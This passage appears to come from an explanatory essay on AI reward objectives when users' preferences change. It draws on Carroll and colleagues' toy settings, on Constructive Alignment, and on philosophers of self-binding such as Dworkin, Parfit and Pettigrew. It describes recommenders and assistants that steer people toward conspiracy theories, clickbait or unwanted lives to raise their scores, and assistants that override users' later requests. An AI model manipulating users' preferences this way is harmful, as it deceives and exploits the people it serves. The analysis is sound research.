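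This release depends on the system keeping to its original plan. If it replans at every step, each new plan starts from influenced Bob and begins by showing him conspiracy theories, so the system never reaches the second action. The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would have stayed ambitious without his assistant, so the objective scores every step by ambitious Derek's preferences, and the assistant makes him a poet.

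The constrained real-time objective maximises the real-time reward but forbids any influence on the person's cognitive states. It allows only policies under which every sequence of those states is exactly as likely as under inaction. This protects Bob and Derek, but it is extremely strict. An assistant could not order Alice healthy dinners if they made her even 1% less likely to lose interest in her health.

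A privileged reward comes from a single state θ* that the designers consider right. The initial reward is the special case where they choose θ₀. Other choices might correct for a person's biases or use an idealised self. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for example, uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put a person in that state and ask for their scores. Even a well-chosen θ* can favour changing a person into someone who hates the result, as ambitious Derek's scores do.

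### Why a short horizon doesn't remove influence

A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change someone today in order to benefit tomorrow, but it can still change them if the action that scores best today also has that effect. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the recommender that can show news or clickbait.

Suppose a new user gives clickbait 3 points and news 2, but seeing one piece of clickbait permanently disillusions them, so they then give clickbait −1 and news 1. A myopic recommender shows clickbait first and news afterwards. Over ten steps, the user's real-time scores total 3 + 9 × 1 = 12. A recommender that plans for all ten steps shows news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. The myopic recommender scores 9 points lower than the planner because it doesn't account for the effect of disillusioning the user. A recommender with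 a frozen initial reward does worse than both, because it shows clickbait ten times and totals 3 − 9 = −6.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can also reward new kinds of influence. A recommender that plans over months might learn to encourage compulsive use because it raises later engagement, which a myopic system would have no incentive to do. Shortening the horizon to prevent addiction could then bring the clickbait back.

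A system may also be less myopic than it looks. In 2016 YouTube chose each video to maximise the predicted watch time of the whole session. The system chose one video at a time, but the prediction included the effects of later recommendations. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version, each round improves the policy for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions this process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real recommenders depart from these conditions, because audiences change and other software filters and reorders the recommendations.

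### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing one self over another. It first defines a policy's value for each state θ as the expected total when θ scores every step:

EU_θ(π) = E_π [ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

It then selects a policy in two stages:

- A policy qualifies as "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if EU_θ(π) is at least as high as EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ. A state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring.
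- Among the qualifying policies, the designer discards any that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. Any policy that remains is acceptable. Economists call such a policy Pareto efficient.

Inaction always qualifies, because no self can rate inaction as worse than inaction. The rule never adds one self's points to another's, so different selves don't have to use the same scale.

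Carroll and colleagues took the idea for the first stage from game theory, where "individual rationality" means that nobody in a deal would prefer to leave it. The first stage also resembles a test proposed for "nudges", which institutions use to steer people's choices. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and suggested requiring the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD in effect extends Pettigrew's test to longer plans and to selves that might never come into existence.

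The ParetoUD test is hard to pass because every reachable self has a veto. Over three steps, natural Bob gives inaction 30 points. Showing him conspiracy theories even once would reduce the total to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes any policy that has a chance of doing so. His veto still applies if Bob starts out influenced, so ParetoUD can't select the showings even though influenced Bob would much prefer them.

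Alice's four evenings show what the veto costs. Suppose that without an assistant she would eat a dinner that both her selves score at 0. If the assistant orders f fast-food dinners and 4 − f healthy ones, the totals are

early Alice: 2(4 − f) − 3f = 8 − 5f

later Alice: −2(4 − f) + 3f = −8 + 5f

The two selves' totals are always negatives of each other, so no plan can benefit one self without harming the other. Even two healthy dinners followed by two fast-food ones fails, because early Alice scores all four evenings and her total is −2, although Alice would like each dinner when it arrived. Under ParetoUD, the assistant therefore cannot improve on leaving Alice to feed herself.

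This problem gets worse as an assistant becomes more persuasive, because it can bring about more possible selves, each with a veto over its plans. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who detests vegetables, that self would be reachable and could veto salads even if the assistant never created her.

ParetoUD works better when the selves agree that inaction is bad. In Carroll and colleagues' career-choice example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The following scores are illustrative but preserve the example's order of preferences.

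| Who scores | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No policy is best for all three of Taylor's selves, because the cook and the teacher each prefer their own career. But all three prefer either career to staying stuck, so both careers qualify, and the second stage rules out staying stuck. Neither career is better than the other for every self, so the system may choose either. The initial-reward objective would work equally well here, because Taylor while stuck is equally happy with both careers.

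If the cook and the teacher instead gave each other's careers −1, each would veto the other's career and neither would qualify. A coin toss between the two careers would still qualify, because the cook and the teacher would each expect (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 points from it. ParetoUD therefore protects each self only on average. The toss could make Taylor a teacher, for example, even though Taylor's cook self would have preferred to stay stuck.

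### Results in the five toy settings

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies under all eight objectives in five toy settings and used their own judgement to mark each result as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. When several policies tied for best, they showed the one that seemed worst. The table gives the marks for three of the objectives.

| Setting | What the initial-reward objective favours | Mark for initial reward | Mark for real-time reward | Mark for ParetoUD |
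|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy theories | Leaving natural Bob alone, or keeping influenced Bob influenced | Good if he starts natural, bad if he starts influenced | Bad | Good |
| Derek the poet | Making him a poet | Bad | Good | Good |
| Clickbait | Showing clickbait at every step | Bad | Good | Good |
| Diana and the personal trainer | Leaving tired Diana alone, or nudging energised Diana at every step | Roughly good if she starts tired, unclear if she starts energised | Unclear | Roughly good |
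| The man who drinks too little water | Frightening him into drinking more | Unclear | Roughly good | Unclear |

The initial-reward objective gets an unqualified "good" only when Bob starts in his natural state. Constrained real-time reward has the best record, with three results marked good and two roughly good, because it leads to inaction in all five settings, if news counts as inaction for the recommender. Carroll and colleagues built these settings to expose harmful influence, which gives an advantage to objectives that favour inaction. Inaction would probably look much worse in examples about tutors or physiotherapists.

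Some of the marks are also easy to dispute. For example, a reader who thinks Derek should get the life he most wanted, even if it makes him less happy, would swap the initial-reward and real-time marks in his row.

Surprisingly, ParetoUD's best policy for the thirsty man is to frighten him. Once he is anxious and aims for three units of water, he scores drinking two units at −5. He would presumably score one unit even lower, since it is further from his target. His anxious self therefore approves of the policy, as does his original self, who wanted him to drink two units. Neither self's scores reflect that he would never have become anxious under inaction. A policy can pass ParetoUD's test and still leave someone in a state of mind they would have been better off without.

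### Same mathematics, different judgements

Diana's problem has the same transitions and scores as Bob's, so any objective that uses only this structure must recommend corresponding actions in both. A system that optimises the real-time objective over three steps or more shows Bob conspiracy theories and nudges Diana, while under ParetoUD it does neither.

Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. If they are right, no objective that depends only on the problem's structure is right in both cases. Carroll and colleagues call this an unidentifiability argument. Someone who considers the trainer paternalistic could reject this pair, but any one pair of structurally identical problems with different right answers is enough for the argument.

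Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single problem in which the person randomly starts as either Bob or Diana. They claim that any objective must go wrong in one of the two cases. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a designer could write an objective that explicitly scores conspiracy theories differently from workouts. They accept that designers can do this for simple examples, but they are concerned about systems such as social media recommenders, which can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, so nobody could write a separate rule for every kind of influence.

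A natural objection is that the model omits many differences between Bob's and Diana's situations, and that a richer description would distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but answer that it would be very hard to include everything morally relevant, especially as scores.

If the designers add the fact that the conspiracy theories gave Bob false beliefs and the workouts gave Diana none, the two problems are no longer identical, so an objective can treat them differently. But the real-time objective would still favour influencing Bob unless the new fact changed somebody's scores, and the scores Bob gives after being influenced wouldn't change, because he would think his beliefs were true. To protect him, the designers would have to add a rule, such as ignoring the scores a person gives while deceived. The added fact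 makes it possible to apply that rule, but the designers would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

The designers could instead record what each person wants to become. Tired Diana may wish she were someone who enjoyed exercise, whereas natural Bob has no wish to be a conspiracy theorist. This difference may be closer to why people judge the two cases differently. However, influenced Bob may be glad he changed, so the designers would still have to decide whose wishes count. They would also have to decide what to do about someone like Derek, who wants a change he will regret.

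*Moral Change or Noise?* distinguishes "legitimate" preference changes, which an AI system should ideally follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. It argues that a system which misses legitimate changes will lose some of its users' trust. Drawing the distinction requires knowing what caused each change, so it would be useful to add the causes to the description of Bob and Diana. The reply therefore refutes the claim that Bob and Diana are indistinguishable, but people must still make a moral judgement about which causes are legitimate, and so about which of the two the system may influence.

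### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* makes some of these judgements explicit. It criticises ParetoUD as so conservative that it would probably often recommend inaction in practice. It treats influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and proposes limits on it. The system would estimate the person's well-being over the whole interaction and maximise that estimate under five constraints:

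- **Inner coherence.** Conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person's dissatisfaction with what happened, as judged at the end, must stay below a limit.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total.
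- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect the person's preferences must not grow, on average.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints would handle several of the toy settings better than a frozen reward does. Epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories add to his factual errors, while workouts needn't add to hers. Reflective endorsement would stop Derek's assistant, because Derek as a poet rejects the life it gave him. Bounded influence limits lock-in. Suppose Bob starts influenced, the baseline is inaction, and the distance between his two states is 1. Each later step at which the system keeps him influenced adds 1 to the total, so a limit of 3 would require the system to stop keeping him influenced after three such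 steps.

The same limit would allow Diana only three energised steps, unless the designers chose a different baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the baseline should depend on context, and that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. If Diana's baseline were a human trainer who nudged her just as often, the AI trainer's nudges would not count towards the limit.

The formula for bounded influence can also miss influence, because it compares average preferences. Suppose a number from 0 (fast food) to 1 (healthy food) describes Alice's tastes, and under the baseline she would stay at 0.5. If a policy has an even chance of pushing her to 0 or to 1, her average is still 0.5, so the formula measures no influence, even though the policy always changes her tastes drastically. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence, because it compares the probability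 of each sequence of states.

The constraints can also rule out every policy, including inaction. If Alice's friends keep giving her bad medical advice that the assistant can't correct, her factual errors will grow whatever the assistant does, so no policy will satisfy epistemic integrity.

*Constructive Alignment* presents the framework as a sketch and reports no experiments. It leaves open how to measure conflict and influence, where to set the limits, and which baseline to use. It also acknowledges that other constraints would be reasonable, and that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already heading towards harm, such as addiction.

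Developers could add some of these constraints to a frozen reward. Bounded influence could stop an assistant from making Derek a poet, but it would let Alice's assistant keep ordering healthy dinners after her tastes had changed on their own. Reflective endorsement would help Alice, because by the end of the year she would object to those dinners. But like the final-reward objective, it relies on the person's judgement at the end, so an assistant could also satisfy it by persuading her to approve.

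## Whether an earlier preference should bind a later self

Developers who keep Alice's early reward fixed because she foresaw that she would change her mind are claiming that the earlier Alice has authority over the later one. Philosophers have tested similar claims against cases in which people ask others to restrain them or leave instructions for a time when they will think differently.

### Ulysses and his crew

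In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has the crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to let him go.

The social theorist Jon Elster made the story of Ulysses and the Sirens the standard example of self-binding. On Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) presents it, a person commits herself when she does something now that removes some of her later options. Alice's first instruction did this by taking fast food off her future menus. Elster thinks people prefer whatever they choose, so nobody can choose against their preference of the moment. On this view, Ulysses needs the ropes because willpower can't hold him back once he wants to go to the Sirens.

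In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling studied everyday versions of the problem, such as New Year's resolutions. He is sure that more people quit smoking at New Year than on any other day, and that more of them succeed then than on April Fool's Day. If a person were a single, consistent chooser, she wouldn't need a special date to do what she already wanted. The pattern makes more sense if her present self is looking for help against a later one.

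Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both versions of Ulysses give clear orders, and ordinarily a later order cancels an earlier one. The obvious answer is that the earlier Ulysses knew the song would change his mind even though he would learn nothing that justified the change. Alice could say the same if she expected to give in to a craving, but not if she later decided that she had worried too much about her health.

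In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) uses two deathbed cases to distinguish temptation from a real change in values. In the first, adapted from earlier philosophers, Bill is a lifelong atheist who values facing death without religious comfort, but when he is dying, he is terrified and wants a priest. In the second, Brenda, also an atheist, finds God after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too calls for a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have changed, but that Bill still holds his old values and fear is interfering with his ability to act on them.

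If Pettigrew is right, restraining someone who is tempted is fairly easy to defend, because it serves values she still has. Restraining someone like Brenda requires a further argument. As with Alice, their requests alone don't show whose values have changed. Bill might also object that he has learned something about dying that he couldn't have known when he was healthy.

Alice has more time than Bill or Brenda. Her assistant could make her wait a day before it lifted her ban on fast food, which would stop many lapses but only briefly delay her if she had really changed her mind.

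### Margo's directive

Advance directives are probably the closest thing in medicine to a fixed preference. A competent adult states which treatments she would accept or refuse if she later became unable to decide. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) retells the best-known case, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia, but she eats heartily and spends hours happily looking at the same magazines. A medical student who knew her described her as "one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin supposes that, before her illness, Margo refused all life-extending treatment in the event of dementia. He asks whether, if she catches pneumonia, her doctors should withhold antibiotics that would easily cure it.

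In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) thinks that respecting the autonomy of a person with dementia requires following the directives she gave while competent. He starts by asking why we should respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. This answer gives directives little support, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. It also fails to explain why we let people act against what they consider their own interests, as when a smoker wishes he didn't smoke or a patient gives up treatment so that someone else can have it.

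Dworkin favours the view that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. On this view, a person who writes a directive is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led, including the part she lives with dementia. He calls her right to make this decision in advance "precedent autonomy".

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he does beg. If he is still competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident has deranged him and he is likely to recover his senses, they should refuse. The prospect of regret is the same in both cases, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin's explanation is that only a competent person's plea is a new exercise of autonomy and so cancels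 the old decision.

This argument supports the earlier Margo's wishes much more strongly than the earlier Alice's. Alice is competent when she asks for fast food, and Dworkin says that at least some people who give in to temptation are still exercising their autonomy. Although he is one of the strongest defenders of past decisions, his reasoning suggests that Alice's assistant should place the order. His reasoning would support a frozen reward mainly for people who later lose the capacity to run their own lives.

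The law professor Rebecca Dresser rejects Dworkin's conclusion even for Margo. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dresser*, an article by the University of Virginia School of Law, she adds that people writing a directive may not foresee how they would experience dementia. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she also appeals to society's duty to protect the interests of people with disabilities, including Margo as she is now.

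According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dresser also objects that Margo has become a new person, to whom the directive no longer applies. Dworkin believes that a person survives even the most serious dementia, and concedes that many of his arguments would fail if this were false.

Dresser's point about foresight doesn't depend on whether Margo is still the same person. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong, and her doctors have a good reason to ignore her instruction. If she refused because she thought a life ending in dementia was a worse life, however pleasant, her happiness doesn't show that she was mistaken. Dworkin accepts that his view can require doctors to let a patient die while she pleads to live. He says they may have humane reasons to treat her anyway, but that doing so would violate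 her autonomy.

### Wanting an outcome and asking to be refused

Dworkin limits precedent autonomy to actual decisions that anticipated the patient's present circumstances. In one American case, a family persuaded a judge to end a man's care by arguing that he had always loved physical activity and so wouldn't have wanted to live without it. Dworkin thinks an inference like this may help establish what is best for the man but doesn't carry the authority of a decision he made himself.

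The same limit matters for reward learning. "I would rather have a salad than a hamburger" is a preference about an outcome. "If I ask for a hamburger later, refuse" is an instruction about a future disagreement. A person can have the first preference and reject the second instruction:

| Preference today | If she asks for a hamburger next year | What she chooses when comparing dinners today |
|---|---|---|
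| Salad | Refuse it | Salad |
| Salad | Order it | Salad |

Alice is in the first row, and most people who prefer salad are probably in the second. Comparisons between dinners can't distinguish the two cases, and most data used to learn rewards consist of comparisons like these. An assistant with a frozen reward will keep choosing salad in both cases, so freezing the reward has the same effect as an instruction that most users never gave.

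Developers could ask the user directly what the assistant should do if her requests change. They could also have her choose between menus of options. Under the economic theory that Milli studied, such choices can reveal a wish to avoid temptation. But an answer she gives in her first week wouldn't settle whether she could withdraw it later.

Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman shows how hard it can be to say whether a later self may withdraw an earlier self's request. The nobleman, a socialist who will one day inherit a large estate, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He expects his ideals to fade, so he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that the young man she made the promise to is gone, and that the older one cannot release her from it.

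Pettigrew describes Parfit as holding that a person can release someone from a promise only if he is closely connected, through memories, beliefs and character, to the self who received it. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) treats this connection as a matter of degree and argues that past commitments bind less as it weakens. A weak connection therefore gives the older man less power to cancel the young man's arrangements, but it also makes those arrangements more like one person giving away another's property.

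### Desires that a person no longer has

Carroll and colleagues adapted their example of Derek from Parfit's example of the poet. As a young man, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. He had lost the desire by the time he wrote about it, which raises the simpler question of whether it still gave him a reason to write poems.

Many wishes are conditional on the person still having them. A child who asks for a toy for her next birthday usually wants it only if she is still interested by then, so buying something else if she has lost interest doesn't wrong her earlier self. Parfit chose an unconditional desire to make the question harder, but many philosophers still answer that it gives him no reason to act once he has lost it. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years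 ago.

Parfit's example also creates a problem for people who give weight to future desires. If a desire can count for someone before he has it, it isn't obvious why a desire he has lost should count for nothing. One reply is that he can still experience the satisfaction or frustration of a future desire. But some desires aren't about experience, as when a person wants his children to do well after his death.

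Pettigrew argues that past values can count, at least when an earlier self made sacrifices. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and she studied hard at school because she knew music might not pay. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became fascinated by physics. Now friends invite her to join a band and, on the same day, a university offers her a place to study physics, which her earlier work helped her earn.

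Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. Most people would think it reasonable for Roshni to give this hope some weight. Pettigrew thinks Blandine may likewise give weight to what her earlier selves wanted. One objection is that the grandmother still held her wish when she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that Blandine is better understood as a series of selves, none of whom changed her values before she was replaced. A reader who thinks of Blandine as one person who changed her mind will find this unconvincing.

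### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew's general proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. She should use her present beliefs when deciding, because they already take account of what she used to know. Her present values have no such advantage, so he averages the values of all her selves:

U(option) = α₁U_past(option) + α₂U_present(option) + α₃U_future(option)

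The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose Alice now prefers fast food but expects to develop heart trouble and care about her health more than ever. Past Alice scored a healthy dinner at 2 and fast food at −3, present Alice scores them at −2 and 3, and future Alice will score them at 4 and −4.

| Weights (past, present, future) | Healthy dinner | Fast food | Better choice |
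|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (as with a frozen reward) | 2 | −3 | Healthy dinner |
| 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 3 | Fast food |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Healthy dinner |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.1 | Fast food |

The last two rows give past Alice the same weight and differ only in how much the present and future count. Critics can fairly say that the choice of weights determines the answer. Pettigrew responds that the weights should reflect how closely the present self is connected to each of the others, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices from which one self benefits. These considerations can help Alice think about her choice, but they don't determine whether future Alice should get 0.3 or 0.1. She also has to put all her selves' scores on one scale, which some philosophers think is impossible even within a single life.

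Another problem Pettigrew discusses is that the rule can give different advice depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the only outcomes are adopting and not adopting, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he divides adopting according to whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, its score falls to 0. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about.

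The 0 in this example seems to be a mistake, because its calculation uses probabilities that don't match the beliefs Pettigrew gives his future selves. With matching probabilities, adoption scores 2 under both descriptions. The problem may still arise in other cases.

Pettigrew says that Blandine may consider her past selves, but he also argues that a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her earlier selves owes it to them to give their preferences some weight. For example, if Alice is healthy today because she endured years of dull dinners, she might owe something to the earlier self who endured them.

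The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles about obligations between people. He argued that someone can't throw a book into your house and then demand payment, even if you enjoy the book. Pettigrew replies that almost every political system enforces some obligations that people didn't agree to, such as taxes. But Nozick objected mainly to enforcement, and Pettigrew's theory is about how Alice should choose. Even if she owes it to her past self to eat a healthy dinner, it doesn't follow that her AI assistant may enforce that obligation by refusing her order.

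### Values that a person cannot yet judge

Both early and late preferences are less reliable when they concern experiences the person has never had. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what some experiences will be like until they have them, and that some of these experiences also change what they value. A childless person asked to score life as a parent has no experience to judge it by, and becoming a parent may change their values so that they would score it differently.

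A natural reply is to ask other people. If 80% of similar parents are glad they had children, a childless person can use that figure to estimate her own chance of being glad. Paul answers that basing such a personal decision on strangers' reports would disconnect it from the person's own view of who she is. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Someone who cares mainly about how her life goes may still prefer to use the statistics.

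Reward learning does not detect when a person is guessing about an experience they have not had. If developers ask Alice to compare descriptions of two lives, one with children and one without, the fitting procedure will produce a score for each. Freezing those scores would give her guess priority over what she later learned from experience.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who deliberately work towards values they don't yet have. Someone who finds most classical music boring might take a class in it because she suspects she is missing something. She can't fully explain what is good about the music, because that is what she hopes to learn. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she can only partly grasp. Callard argues that acting on such reasons can be rational, even though neither the student's present tastes nor her future ones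 fully explain why she should start.

If an assistant learned this student's reward from her ratings of the first ten concerts, it would stop buying tickets. She might want it to keep buying them precisely because her ratings are low, in which case her earlier self would be asking others not to treat her present tastes as final.

Critics can object that people easily mistake a sales pitch or a wish to impress for a glimpse of real value, and that many who try to love opera never do. Callard's account allows for failed attempts, but it depends on the person directing her own effort. An assistant that noticed she might come to enjoy opera therefore couldn't justify pushing her towards it by calling the result her aspiration.

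### How the change came about

One could avoid ranking the two selves by asking whether the change between them happened in an acceptable way. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A fixed reward risks preventing legitimate changes. For example, an assistant that optimises for the values George already has may never suggest a hobby that would give him new ones.

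Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts even though they bore him initially. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. The third picks up the interest from a recommender system that keeps playing jazz videos. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why most people object to the second case. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far the person directed the change, and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. The recommender case falls between the other two.

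Looking at the process avoids relying on the person's later approval, which can be misleading even when nobody has manipulated her. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Once the child was born, she would love that particular child and be sincerely glad she hadn't waited, but this doesn't show that she should conceive now. Pettigrew credits Paul and Sunstein with raising the same concern about judging nudges by later approval.

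Good changes that a person can't stop halfway are a problem for Ammann's test. A patient might agree to a treatment that will lift her depression and change what she cares about, but be unable to steer its effects. One reply is that she directed the change by giving informed consent. But Alice also gave informed consent when she told her assistant to refuse her, and the refusal then limits her ability to change course. The test supports Alice's first instruction because she chose it freely, and her second because she needs to be able to redirect the process.

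A person can also reason freely to a terrible conclusion. Ammann doesn't claim that self-direction is a complete test. She treats legitimacy as a question about how values changed, separate from whether the new values are good, so an assistant would still need other grounds for refusing to help. Applying the test also requires knowing what caused a change, and a record of Alice's dinner orders won't show whether she thought carefully about her health or saw a hundred hamburger adverts.

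### Preferences about preferences

People often have views about what they want to want. Harry Frankfurt made this idea central to the philosophy of action in 1971, with examples such as an addict who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. In a milder example from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He admires his friend Gail's balance of the two and expects to become more like her if he spends time with her. An assistant that had learned only his present tastes would keep him away from Gail's jokes.

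Preferences about preferences could sometimes settle a conflict between selves. If Alice orders a hamburger but wishes she didn't want it, her present self agrees with her earlier one about which desire should win. But if she orders it and is pleased to have stopped worrying about food, her preferences about preferences have changed along with her tastes, so they give no extra reason to side with her earlier self. They help only when they are more stable than the preferences they are supposed to judge, which researchers would have to measure.

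*Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI system also learn these higher-level preferences, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether a person's actions or her stated wishes reflect what she really wants. The system would start with the preferences her behaviour suggests, then correct for influences she regards as biases, such as prejudice or worry. In this simple version, higher-level preferences always override lower ones.

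That ordering can go wrong if the system stops too early. Suppose someone wants her choice between two desserts not to depend on whether a third is available. The rule seems sensible, since it would be odd to switch from apple pie to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. But at a dinner she might politely take the second-largest slice of cake, so removing the largest would change her choice. If she thought about it, she would probably prefer the polite choice to following her rule. A system that knew only the rule would wrongly correct a choice she endorses.

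The system also has to find out what the higher-level preferences are, and asking can change them. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people form many preferences while answering questions about them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and they often value an option more after choosing it. Alice would probably answer "Do you want to stay in control of your health?" differently from "Do you want your assistant to overrule you?", although both questions concern the same instruction.

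To prevent the system from manipulating the answers, *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests using evidence the system can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. The system would then estimate the person's past reward function rather than their current one. This would protect Alice from an assistant that talked her into new wishes about herself. But if she had revised those wishes on her own, the assistant would still follow the old ones, and someone would have to explain why her earlier view of who she should become outranks her present one.
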